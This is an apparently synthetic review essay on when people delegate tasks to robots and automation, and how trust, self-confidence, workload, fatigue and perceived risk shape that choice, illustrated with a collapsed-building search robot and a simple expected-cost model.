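# Delegating to and relying on robots under risk, fatigue and cognitive overload

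## What it means to delegate a task to a robot

Delegating to a robot means deciding to give it all or part of a task that a person would otherwise carry out or direct. The person delegating must also decide how closely to watch the robot and when to take the task back, and may have to do so while tired, overloaded or afraid. People already faced these decisions with autopilots, factory controllers and computer decision aids, and much of the research comes from work on those earlier systems.

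Disaster response shows the problem clearly because the reason for using a robot is plain. Rescuers often cannot enter a damaged building until someone has put out the fire or shored up the structure. Fabian and von Stryk (2025) point out in *Hector UI* that this can take hours, and that teams increasingly send robots to gather information from places people cannot yet reach.

In an imagined case, a building has partly collapsed, and someone may be alive in a void behind a gap in the rubble. An operator stands outside with a small tracked robot that carries cameras and a heat sensor. The operator can let the robot search the void on its own, steer it by hand using the camera picture, or leave it outside and ask a human searcher to crawl in. A robot searching alone may drive past a survivor. Steering it takes most of the operator's attention, and the slab above the void may fall on a human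 searcher.

### Delegation, reliance and compliance

When the operator decides to start the autonomous search, that decision is delegation, and leaving the robot in charge for the next ten minutes without stepping in is reliance. If the operator has instead been steering by hand and accepts an on-screen prompt recommending autonomous mode, the robot ends up in the same mode, but following the prompt's recommendation is compliance. Sending a searcher to a spot that the robot has flagged is also compliance.

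People seem to delegate to automation, comply with prompts to use it, and keep relying on it for different reasons. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators perform four tasks at once on a computer flight-task simulator, with automation available for each. The software logged whether an aviator switched the automation on unprompted (delegation) or after a prompt (compliance), and how long it stayed on (reliance). Delegation depended on the task. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Compliance did not vary with the task but rose with the workload the aviators reported.

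In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. An operator who stops studying the video because the robot's victim detector has raised no alert is relying on the detector in this sense.

### Trust, and why it is not the same as use

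Two definitions of trust dominate the research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapts the idea to machines and defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The rest of this report uses Lee and See's definition because it separates the attitude from anything a person intends or does.

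Mayer and colleagues' model is still useful for describing the steps between attitude and action. A person starts with some general propensity to trust, then judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence and integrity fit a machine awkwardly, so Lee and See's version uses judgements of how well the automation performs, how it works and what it was built to do. If the resulting trust exceeds the perceived risk of the situation, the person takes the risk of depending on the other party, and otherwise does not. The outcome informs the next judgement of ability. In the model, perceived risk covers only the stakes and odds outside the relationship, such as an unstable slab, and not doubts about the partner.

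The proposed comparison of trust with risk does not always predict whether people delegate, since they sometimes use a robot they distrust or do a task themselves when they trust the robot. The operator at the void may distrust the robot's detector after watching it miss a dummy in training, but still send the robot in because the gap is too narrow for a person. Mayer and colleagues recognised that people cooperate without trust when they have no alternative. *Towards a Task-based Metric for Measuring Trust in Autonomous Robots* (Ringe and Porzel, 2023), a proposal for kitchen robots, adds that people may hand a robot a job they distrust it with because the job is boring, disgusting or beyond their own ability. An operator may also trust the autonomous search but steer by hand because, as Lee and See observe of automation generally, there may be no time to engage it or the effort may outweigh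 the benefit.

It is harder to say how often trust and use diverge. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that they usually rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites experiments in which what people said about an aid differed considerably from how they used it. Among the seventeen Army aviators, neither a questionnaire on general propensity to trust, given beforehand, nor one on trust in this automation, given after each trial, predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate link, so the result does not show that no link exists. It is still a good reason not to infer what people will do from what they say about trust.

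Overreliance means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants, and underreliance means relying on it less than its performance warrants. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Because overreliance depends on how well the machine performs, sending a robot that one distrusts is not overreliance in itself. If the robot finds half of all survivors and the alternative is not to search, using it may be right.

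### From remote control to autonomy

A robot may have a great deal of automation or almost none. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly from a distance and, as *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* notes, perceives its surroundings only through sensors and displays. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) describes a range of automation for ground robots. Under direct teleoperation, the robot follows speed and steering commands. Safeguarded teleoperation adds software that enforces limits based on which ground is passable. In shared control, the robot takes over more of the driving, and under supervised autonomy, the person mostly oversees it.

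In the rescue interface that Fabian and von Stryk built, the operator can drive the robot with a gamepad, command single actions such as "go to this point" or "look at that object", or let the robot run a whole mission. During a mission, the operator sees the planned path and the task list and can pause or stop at any time, and the robot may ask the operator to confirm that it has found a victim. But the mission has to stop before the operator can do something that the current autonomous behaviour does not support. Operators often mix the modes, for instance by letting the robot position its arm and then controlling the delicate part manually.

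A more autonomous robot frees its operator's attention. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* notes that a fully teleoperated robot needs a person throughout the task, while a more autonomous one can work alone between orders. However, Frering, Eder and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)*, reported that responders mainly used fully remote-controlled machines with limited skills, partly for technical reasons and partly because emergency crews did not accept full autonomy.

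The level of autonomy can also change during a task, and designers have to choose who may change it. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2024) distinguishes systems in which only the person can change the level, systems in which only the machine can, and "mixed-initiative" systems in which either can. Frering and colleagues planned a robot that would lower its own autonomy when it met circumstances it could not handle. Such a robot could hand the task back to the operator at the void at a time the operator did not choose, and probably a difficult one.

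A single scale of autonomy doesn't show that a robot can have more autonomy in one part of a task than in another, a difference that matters a good deal in rescue. The best-known scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels, from a machine that only does as told to one that makes every decision itself. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses a ten-point scale of this kind. At level 4 the robot suggests an option and the person can choose another, while at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the robot acts. The review also describes four stages that can be automated, each at its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

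In the void, the four stages distinguish sending a robot into danger from letting it decide what to do there. A teleoperated robot takes on all the physical danger while its operator makes every judgement. Letting the robot pick its own path around debris delegates a little of that judgement. Letting it judge whether a warm shape is a person, or whether an empty-looking branch deserves a second pass, delegates much more, although the robot is in no greater danger. Someone who says "I would send the robot" may mean any of these arrangements.

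Even when a robot searches alone, a person has decided that it should search. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* counts a robot as fully autonomous if it performs every action itself, even though a person set the goal. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* uses the terms self-sufficiency, the capability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, the capability to choose one's own goals. Delegation in rescue requires self-sufficiency but hardly any self-directedness.

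### Five conditions that bear on the decision

Five conditions could change what the operator does. They tend to occur together at a disaster, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

Task complexity depends on how many elements someone must handle together and how uncertain those elements are. A void with three branches, loose debris and a patchy radio link is complex no matter who operates the robot. Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that current tasks take up, so it depends on both the task and the person. The same void may take up all of a novice's capacity but leave an experienced operator enough to talk to the medics.

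Fatigue, meaning reduced capacity after long work or lost sleep, is a state of the operator, whether the void is simple or complex. So is acute stress, the short-lived bodily and mental response to threat or time pressure, though something external, such as an aftershock, triggers it. Perceived risk is also in the operator's mind. It is the operator's estimate of how likely the slab is to fall and how bad that would be, and it may be far from the actual risk. The operator has to make several such estimates at once, because the searcher, the survivor or the robot could be harmed.

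The aviator study shows why a property of the task cannot be used to measure the state of the person. Ranes and colleagues varied the order of easy and hard stretches, which made no significant difference to how much the aviators used the automation. The aviators' own workload ratings did predict compliance, averaging 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Both orders included easy and hard stretches, so comparing them was not a strong test of difficulty. The link between workload and compliance is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign aviators to feel overloaded.

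### How researchers measure these things

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), Kohn, de Visser and colleagues found thirty measures in use, sixteen of them self-reports. The most widely used published self-report is a 12-item checklist that covers, for example, whether the system is reliable or deceptive, and critics have found that its scores skew positive. Even more often, researchers write their own questions, frequently just one, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

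The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own performance, effort and frustration, and researchers combine the six ratings into one score. The aviators instead rated their workload by moving a slider on the screen during each trial. Both methods record a person's impression of the workload. The aviators scored about one point higher on the task for every additional 10 percent of task time with the automation on, but they did not report lower workload.

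Logs instead record behaviour: handovers, time under automation, overrides, checks on the machine's work, and how long a person takes to respond to an alarm. Logging does not interrupt the operator, which is an advantage in a rescue, but it does not record reasons. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, note that people may decide to rely on a system whether or not they find it trustworthy. Kohn and colleagues add that busy people may leave automation running simply because they have no attention to spare. If the log at the void shows eleven minutes of autonomous search and no override, the operator may have been confident, out of options, or talking on the radio.

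Ringe and Porzel suggest measuring a person's trust in a robot by the tasks they delegate to it, scoring each task on its difficulty, its danger, whether a mistake could be undone and whether the person supervised. They had not yet tested the scale. It would be hard to use in rubble searches, because one of their reasons for discounting a delegation as evidence of trust is that the person cannot do the task alone, and people could not search many of the voids alone.

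Researchers have tried to measure trust through heart rate, skin conductance, gaze and brain activity, rather than rely on self-report or guesswork. Stites and colleagues found that one brain response to a simulated algorithm's errors was larger when the algorithm was right 90 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time, but their participants only watched and had nothing to delegate. Heart rate is a poor guide to trust because it also responds to stress and workload, both of which are likely to be high in an emergency whatever the operator thinks of the robot.

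Much of the evidence on these questions comes from automation other than robots. Kohn and colleagues left robot terms out of their database search and added only some robot studies by other routes, and the Army aviators sat at a computer with a joystick and a mouse. Limits on human attention probably carry over from such settings to a rescue site, but the physical situation carries over less well. A robot can get stuck or disturb the debris, and its operator may be looking at an outdated image, which is why Fabian and von Stryk show the frame rate and delay in the corner of every camera view. An aviator who switches off the automation gets the task back at once, with everything still on the screen, but an operator who takes over a robot deep inside a collapsed building may first have to work out where it is and which way it is facing.

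## How a person weighs the robot against doing the task alone

The operator at the void can let the robot search on its own or do the search personally, by steering the robot from outside or crawling in. Each option can fail, and each has drawbacks even when it succeeds. A simple way to compare them is to estimate, for each option, how bad its outcome would be on average.

Let r be the robot's chance of searching the void correctly and h the person's chance. L is the loss if the search fails, for example because it misses a survivor. While the robot searches, the operator watches it, and m is the chance that this monitoring catches a robot error and corrects it in time. Monitoring has its own cost, c, mostly in attention. Doing the search oneself costs e, which covers effort, time and any exposure to danger. The expected costs are:

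Robot: (1 − r)(1 − m)L + c

Self: (1 − h)L + e

A robot error does harm only if the operator misses it, so the first line multiplies the chance of a robot error by the chance of a miss. When the operator does the task alone, nobody checks the work, so the second line contains only the chance of an operator error.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) used the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its criterion uses separate miss and false-alarm rates for the person and the machine, the harm from wrong decisions, the benefit from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. A single L is cruder. Missing a survivor is far worse than digging towards a warm pipe, so a fuller calculation would weigh the two errors separately.

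### Why impairment can favour either choice

Suppose, purely for illustration, that r = 0.85, h = 0.95, m = 0.8, L = 100, c = 4 and e = 5, where e is the effort of steering by hand from outside. Robot errors that the operator misses lead to an average loss of 0.15 × 0.2 × 100 = 3, and monitoring adds 4, for a total of 7. Steering by hand leads to an average loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5 from failures and adds 5 in effort, for a total of 10. The operator should therefore delegate, even though they search better than the robot. In the table, one or two of these numbers change at a time.

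| Situation | Robot | Self | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 7 | 10 | Robot |
| Poor monitoring (m = 0.2) | 16 | 10 | Self |
| Poor monitoring and poor manual searching (m = 0.2, h = 0.80) | 16 | 25 | Robot |
| Poor monitoring, little at stake (m = 0.2, L = 10) | 5.2 | 5.5 | Robot |
| Poor monitoring, a person must crawl in (m = 0.2, e = 30) | 16 | 35 | Robot |

In the second row, the operator now monitors poorly but can still search well, perhaps because radio traffic keeps interrupting the monitoring but would stop during hands-on work. The operator should now take the search back. Monitoring this poor prevents 3 in losses but uses up 4 in attention. Ignoring the robot altogether would lead to losses of 15, which is slightly better than monitoring it poorly but worse than steering.

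In the third row, the operator's own searching has deteriorated too. Delegating again has the lower expected loss, as it did at the start, but that loss has more than doubled, and the part due to failed searches has quadrupled from 3 to 12. With these numbers, delegating becomes the better choice again when h drops below 0.89.

The last two rows show how the stakes affect the choice. A poorly monitored robot leaves an uncorrected failure 12 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the operator, and using it saves only 1 in effort. That saving is worth the extra 7 percentage points of failure only if the loss from a failure is below about 14. Above that, the operator should steer by hand. If the gap is too narrow for hand steering and the only alternative is to send someone under the slab, e rises to 30 and the robot is the better choice until the loss reaches about 370. So high risk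 can be a reason to keep the task or to hand it over, depending on whether the danger comes from a failed search or from doing the search.

Impairment can therefore favor either delegating or doing the task alone, depending on whether monitoring or manual skill deteriorates faster. Only measurement can show how much sleep loss or a heavy workload lowers each. Finding that tired people delegate more often would not by itself show overreliance, because they might be right to delegate even if they are much worse off than when rested.

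The formula also favors the robot by assuming that an error, once caught, can be corrected without further loss. An operator who can no longer search well may notice that the robot has skipped a branch of the void but then search that branch badly. Then m should fall along with h, and the robot's advantage in the third row would shrink.

### Trust against self-confidence

Few people at a rescue would do this arithmetic. Lee and See regard expected-value reasoning as a useful standard for how much trust is warranted, but they think that, as a description of how people decide, it overstates their cognitive capacities. They note that experienced decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative.

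A simpler comparison, between trust in the automation and confidence in one's own manual control, describes much of what people do. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments in which people operated a simulated pasteurization plant with three controllers that could each run automatically or by hand. The participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually. They tended to run the plant automatically when trust exceeded self-confidence and manually when it didn't, and they seldom split a trial between the two. Trust and self-confidence, combined with each person's standing bias, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in how much they used the automatic controllers. Later papers usually cite the 1994 article of the same title by Lee and Neville Moray.

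Trust here roughly corresponds to a person's estimate of r, and self-confidence to their estimate of h. If monitoring catches nothing and the two options take equal effort, the cost comparison depends only on whether r is greater than h, so comparing trust with self-confidence gives the right answer. Otherwise it can give the wrong one. In the starting case above, the operator searches better than the robot (0.95 against 0.85), and someone who compared only those two numbers would steer by hand, at a cost of 10 instead of 7. They would be overlooking how much good monitoring improves the results of a mediocre robot.

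In the fourth experiment, Lee's operators checked the automation more often when they distrusted it. This part of their monitoring was sensible, because watching a robot prevents an average loss of (1 − r)mL, which is larger when the robot errs more.

People also departed from the calculation by reacting slowly and following their own biases. Even a brief fault affected trust over several later trials. Operators' individual biases matched their general attitudes towards automation. The Army aviators' questionnaires showed no such link between attitudes and use. The difference may be because the pasteurizer experiments estimated each person's bias from what they did over many trials.

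*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found the same opposing effects in an experiment where people delegated judgments to an AI system. Participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they felt confident in their own judgment, and belief in the AI had the larger effect. Higher self-confidence after one trial predicted less delegation on the next (coefficient −1.08, standard error 0.32). Confidence before the first trial had no significant effect (coefficient −0.23, standard error 0.62), but that estimate was too imprecise to tell whether the effect appears only with experience.

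The difference between a person's trust in a robot and their self-confidence doesn't measure how good the better option is. Someone who rates both the robot and themselves at 0.9 has the same preference as someone who rates both at 0.3, but the second person expects to fail either way. Lee and See cite a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, combined with low self-confidence, put drivers in a double bind and increased their workload. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a designer in a similar position, who had little experience of the task and was the least comfortable participant with delegating to AI. The designer completed 63 percent of the work but rated their cognitive load at 4 out of 5 and their confidence, success and understanding at 1.

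In that study, people who had been more comfortable delegating ended up much more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), although their output was no more valid or complete. An operator's confidence in a delegated search is therefore weak evidence that the search was good.

### How reliance shifts over time

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) modeled how a person switches between automatic and manual control depending on their trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. Their model builds on decision field theory, in which a preference builds up as a person deliberates and becomes a choice when it crosses a threshold.

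At each step in the model, the operator has a belief about how capable the automation is. Trust moves part of the way from its old level towards that belief:

New trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief + random variation

Self-confidence changes in the same way, following the operator's belief about their own manual control. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using manual control switches to automation when preference rises above a threshold θ, and one using automation switches to manual control when preference falls below −θ. Between those two values, the operator keeps using the current mode.

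A hypothetical example shows the resulting delay. It uses Gao and Lee's values of s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, omits random variation, and assumes the operator always perceives the automation's capability accurately. Trust starts at 0.9 and self-confidence stays at 0.6. When the automation's capability drops from 0.9 to 0.2, trust falls to 0.55, then 0.375, then 0.29. The operator takes over only at the third step, when preference is low enough. If the automation then recovers fully, the operator takes five more steps to return to it. Under the cost comparison, with everything else unchanged, the operator would switch as soon as the other option had the lower cost.

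Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurizer in four-minute trials over three days. Each trial began under automatic control, and operators could switch at any time. Faults affected either the automatic or the manual control and grew larger over a run of ten trials. Operators heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant in half of the conditions and meaningless noise in the other half. A simulation of 100 operators accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in reliance across the four conditions.

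That is a good fit, but Gao and Lee chose some of the settings by searching for values that fitted the same data, so it does not test the model on new behaviour. Their checks also suggest that the threshold matters more than the slowness of trust. In the condition where the model fitted best, removing the threshold cut the fit from 79 percent to 6 percent, while letting trust follow belief immediately (s = 1) cut it only to 77 percent. The model mainly captured people's habit of staying in one mode for an entire trial.

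The model also suggests why people sometimes return quickly to automation after a fault and sometimes don't. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even when ignoring its information. With other automation, people can see how well it works only while using it. Gao and Lee simulated both kinds with an identical fault and recovery. The simulated operators abandoned both at the same rate, but they were slower to return to automation they could observe only in use, because under manual control they couldn't tell that it had recovered. This result fits an earlier experiment in which trust in an automatic pump controller never fully recovered after the controller improved.

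Autonomous search is mostly of the second kind. Once the operator takes the controls, they can no longer see what the robot would have found on its own. If the robot misses one dummy early in a shift, the operator could keep steering by hand for hours based on an outdated estimate of r.

Gao and Lee expected people to use a higher threshold when a decision is important, complex or risky, because they deliberate longer. In the theory they extended, the threshold also rises with the time available, so a tight deadline should lower it and make people switch with less evidence. The pasteurizer study did not vary time limits. When someone is alive inside a collapsed building, the stakes are high and the deadline is short, and the model alone is not enough to predict which would affect the threshold more.

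### Capability and intention

Even a capable robot may search in a way its operator wouldn't choose. It might cover five voids quickly when the operator would rather be certain about one. When comparing delegation with doing the task alone, r therefore has to mean the chance that the robot does what the operator wants, not just what its designers built it to do.

Xie, Bodala and colleagues, in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), tested how a robot's capability and attitude to risk affect whether people rely on it. In their study, 400 people recruited online played a game with a simulated drone. In each round the drone chose between two locations, and the player could accept its choice or give up points to take over and pick a location. In the search task, the locations differed in weather and number of targets. The drone was either more or less capable,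 and either took risks or avoided them. The more capable version succeeded 66 percent of the time in a thunderstorm, while the less capable one always failed in rain or storms. Players saw the results of five search rounds, then made three decisions about mapping and three about fighting fires without seeing the outcomes.

Half of the players believed they were dealing with a robot, and Xie and colleagues based their main analysis on those 200. Players judged both properties from what the drone did. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones' ability at 0.52 and the others' at 0.29. Higher ratings of ability made delegation more likely. The effect of risk-taking depended on the player. Among people who preferred the riskier option, moving the rating of the drone's risk-taking from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplied the odds of delegating by about nine. Among people who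 preferred the safer option, it cut the odds to about a sixth. (In the mapping task, the preference was for accuracy over coverage.)

Overall trust helped to predict delegation, but a statistical model using only the trust rating predicted it clearly worse than one that also included capability and intention. Leaving out intention worsened the predictions more than leaving out capability. An operator who thinks a robot takes the wrong chances may do the task alone, even if the robot scores well on a general trust questionnaire.

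This is a reasonable use of information, and people in the game were partly following the calculation. They were less discriminating when the task changed. A drone's ability to photograph targets in bad weather is poor evidence that it can put out fires. Yet players' ratings of its ability moved only slightly more between searching and firefighting (0.17) than between searching and mapping (0.14), two tasks that used the same ability. An operator might similarly treat a robot's good record in open corridors as evidence of how it will perform in rubble.

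The other 200 players believed that another person was flying the drone, although the same software made its choices. They reported more trust but did not delegate significantly more often. Lee and See describe an earlier experiment with a similar deception. Operators of a simulated plant could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to a supposed colleague, and their trust was more closely tied to delegation when the partner was a machine. One explanation is that people feel fully responsible for what a machine does but share responsibility with a human colleague.

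In Xie and colleagues' game, players who took over chose a location, but the drone still flew the mission. They were deciding whether to delegate a judgment, and neither their own skill nor anyone's safety was at stake. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how people weigh sending a robot under a slab against crawling there themselves.

### Competence, initiative and manner

A robot's friendliness should affect the choice between delegating a task and doing it alone only if it changes how well the robot works or how easy it is to monitor. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) examined whether friendliness affects delegation anyway. They analysed responses from 373 Italian adults who directed NAO, a small humanoid robot, through a web page. Participants chose a tower of four coloured blocks and told the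 robot which piece to move, and a video showed the robot pressing a button to move that piece.

The study varied whether the robot completed the tower, and whether it did only what the participant asked or also moved the next piece unprompted, which the researchers treated as autonomy. It also varied whether the robot was agreeable, gesturing and making cheerful remarks, or disagreeable, staying seated and complaining that moving pieces was boring. Participants then said how much of a new tower they would direct step by step and how much they would leave to the robot.

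The robot's competence had by far the clearest effect on delegation, which averaged 3.91 out of 5 after a success and 2.64 after a failure. Neither its personality nor its autonomy changed delegation on average. The agreeable robot inspired warmer feelings, measured as affective trust, but delegation depended on how people judged the robot's ability and adherence to instructions, not on those feelings. People seem to have ignored the robot's charm when deciding what to delegate, as they should when weighing the robot against doing the task alone.

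The effect of initiative depended on whether the robot was agreeable and whether it succeeded. For an agreeable robot that succeeded, acting unprompted raised delegation from 3.27 to 4.15, and for one that failed, it lowered delegation from 3.03 to 2.16. That makes sense, because a robot that takes extra steps does more good when it is competent and more harm when it isn't. But the disagreeable robot showed no such pattern, and weighing the robot against doing the task alone doesn't explain why its manner should remove the effect. This three-way interaction needs to be replicated before other work relies on it.

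The delegation score should also be interpreted with care. Cantucci and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1, where the robot works alone, to 5, where the person directs every move, yet they interpret higher averages as more delegation. Their conclusions hold only if they reversed the scores before the analysis. The robot's features and the two kinds of trust together explained 18 percent of the variation in delegation, leaving most of the differences between participants unexplained. Participants also could not choose to build the tower themselves, so the study did not capture the role of self-confidence in that choice, and they lost nothing if the tower failed.

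### What people want to keep for themselves

These experiments gave people a task and a machine, but Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked more broadly which tasks people would hand to AI. They collected 992 usable survey responses on 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to cleaning the house, or about ten per task. Half of the responses were about doing the task oneself and half were about asking someone else to do it. People chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with human help, and full automation.

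Lubars and Tan found no task for which people preferred full automation on average, and the most common choice was for a person to lead with AI help. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability, at 0.52 for one's own tasks and 0.59 for someone else's. It correlated nearly as strongly with trust that the AI would protect one's interests and share one's values, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding about intention. Ratings of a task's risk had no significant correlation with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of comparisons.

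Self-confidence made less difference in the survey than the pasteurizer experiments would suggest. People's confidence in their ability to do their own tasks did not correlate significantly with how much they would delegate. When they imagined asking an expert, lower confidence in the expert went with slightly more delegation to AI (a correlation of −0.16). Self-confidence may guide delegation mainly when people have recent experience to base it on. Lee's operators had practised the task and could see how well they did on each trial, whereas the survey respondents were often imagining work they had never done.

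Some survey answers suggest that e can be low or even negative, because people value doing certain tasks themselves. On the four-point scale, reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8, near the level where a person leads, while scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3, where the AI leads. People rated the meeting as riskier but found the stories much more motivating. Each average came from about five people, so the example is only suggestive. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) also raises the possibility that handing an activity to an AI agent could reduce its value to the person, even if the agent succeeds.

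Lubars and Tan expected preferences to change as machines improved, and AI has improved a great deal since 2019. Their respondents could also choose to stay in charge without having to do the work, watch the machine or put anyone in danger, so the survey cannot show how many would still want a person to lead if leading meant crawling into the void.

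## Perceived risk

Higher stakes can make people delegate more or less to a robot, depending on what they think could go wrong. A worse outcome from a failed search is a reason to choose whichever option leaves fewer errors uncorrected, while danger to the person searching is a reason to use the robot. An operator who calls the void search "risky" may mean either kind of risk.

The slab could crush a searcher who crawls in. The robot could knock debris onto the survivor or people nearby, rupture a gas pipe, or get stuck permanently. The mission could also fail without new damage if the robot drives past the survivor. The cost comparison would need a further term for damage the robot causes, because a robot could find the survivor and still bring down a wall.

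In a review of theories of trust, Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker draw a related distinction between perceived situational risk, which comes from the circumstances, and perceived relational risk, which comes from depending on a particular partner. An operator who fears the slab perceives situational risk, and one who fears that the robot will hit the slab perceives relational risk. They report a strong negative relationship between perceived relational risk and trust.

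### Harm to people and harm to property

Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, varied what a machine could damage. Their 43 participants, aged 25 on average, played a computer game about delivering packages. On each of 108 trips they chose between an automated vehicle and manual delivery. The vehicle was a forklift in a warehouse, a delivery vehicle in a city, or a robot carrying a liver to an operating room. A map showed people, valuable goods, both or neither along the route. When it showed neither, the vehicle could damage only itself.

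Players also saw the vehicle's past errors by mileage, which corresponded to a reliability of 60, 80 or 100 percent. An adviser, labelled as an engineer, an AI or statistical software, recommended either the vehicle or manual delivery. The label did not significantly affect how closely players said they followed the advice. Manual delivery never failed or hurt anyone, but it cost wages. Liehner and colleagues call choosing the vehicle "reliance", but strictly speaking it was delegation, because players decided before each trip and could not step in afterwards.

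Players delegated 64 percent of trips when only the vehicle was at risk and 73 percent when property was. They delegated 36 percent when people were at risk and 42 percent when both people and property were, but this difference was not significant. In interviews, players said that no amount of money could justify injuring someone, and that possible injuries mattered more than any damage to goods.

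Higher stakes reduced delegation only when people could get hurt. Players called property damage negligible and said they often took more chances when nothing else was at stake. That explains why the risk to property did not deter them, but not why they delegated more when property was at risk than when only the vehicle was. Liehner and colleagues report no direct test of that difference, so it may not be reliable.

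Risk to data similarly doesn't seem to deter software users from delegating. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), people could perform operations themselves or ask a chat assistant. They averaged 0.39 chat interactions for deletions, the most destructive operation, and 0.25 for updates. How much they used the assistant depended more on the person than on the task. The study suggests that people may respond to risk by using an assistant more carefully rather than less often, which a count of handovers would not show.

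In the delivery game, the danger to people mattered most when the vehicle could fail. With a perfectly reliable vehicle, players still delegated 83 percent of trips when people were at risk and 80 percent when people and property were. Every combination of conditions came up equally often, so the published averages also imply how players treated the less reliable vehicles:

| | People on the route | No people on the route |
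|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 100 percent reliable | 82% delegated | 97% delegated |
| Vehicle 60 or 80 percent reliable | 18% delegated | 54% delegated |

The cost comparison predicts most of this pattern, because the size of a loss doesn't matter if the vehicle never fails. It does not predict the remaining gap between 82 and 97 percent. Players may have doubted that a vehicle with no past failures guaranteed a safe trip, a possibility Liehner and colleagues also raise.

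Reliability had a large effect overall. Players delegated 27 percent of trips to the least reliable vehicle, 45 percent to the middle one and 89 percent to the perfect one. Liehner and colleagues suggest that the 11 percent of trips not delegated to the perfect vehicle may reflect underreliance. But the game alternately paid 10 percent more and 10 percent less for manual delivery than the expected profit from automation. Manual delivery should therefore have been more profitable about half the time, even with a perfect vehicle, so choosing it on 11 percent of trips is poor evidence of underreliance.

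The setting had a small effect on delegation even though the rules stayed the same. Players delegated 56 percent of trips in the warehouse, 54 percent in the city and 52 percent in the hospital. They saw the hospital as fragile and warehouse workers as trained to work around machines. Perceived risk can therefore differ when actual risk doesn't, and it may depend on whether the people exposed are prepared. For example, a rescue team might accept a robot working close to firefighters but not close to a trapped survivor.

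The game had no real consequences. Players received no payment, took about four seconds over a typical choice, and learned of injuries only from a feedback panel and a running count. With a real forklift, they might have been more cautious, or less willing to accept the downsides of avoiding it. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to rescue is that the manual option in the game was completely safe, whereas in a real rescue someone may get hurt because the operator did not delegate.

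### Responsibility for harm

Players may also have avoided the vehicle because they would have felt responsible for an accident. Someone who sends an unreliable forklift past workers when a safe alternative exists has chosen to put them at risk. But Liehner and colleagues did not measure feelings of responsibility, and players who simply did not want anyone to get hurt would have made the same choices.

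An experiment could separate the two motives by making manual delivery just as likely to injure someone. If people still preferred manual delivery, concern about the number of injuries could not be the reason. Responsibility might also lead people to delegate, if they expected others to blame the machine or its manufacturer. But if, as suggested earlier, people feel fully responsible for what a machine does and share responsibility with a human colleague, responsibility might make them less willing to delegate to a machine.

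Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, examined the closely related wish to stay in control. They asked 21 people, all under 35 and mostly women, to imagine using four versions of a household robot. One was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations and then worked alone, one was steered remotely by a hired professional, and one was controlled by the user. Participants rated how much control, responsibility and influence over decisions they would have, and ranked the robots for household tasks.

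As tasks became riskier, participants put more weight on keeping control, for example when the robot would prepare a snack for a child with allergies. But they could feel some control without steering the robot. Their sense of agency depended more on who had determined the robot's behaviour than on whether it moved by itself. On a five-point scale, sense of agency was about 0.9 points lower with the robot that learned from the user than with the one the user steered. It was about 1.9 points lower with the fully autonomous robot and about 2.0 points lower with the professionally operated one.

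An operator at the void might keep some of that feeling while the robot searches alone if they set the search pattern beforehand. The survey only weakly supports this idea, because participants did not operate anything and only imagined the danger to themselves or their families. The agency score also combines responsibility with five other ratings, so the contribution of responsibility cannot be separated from the rest.

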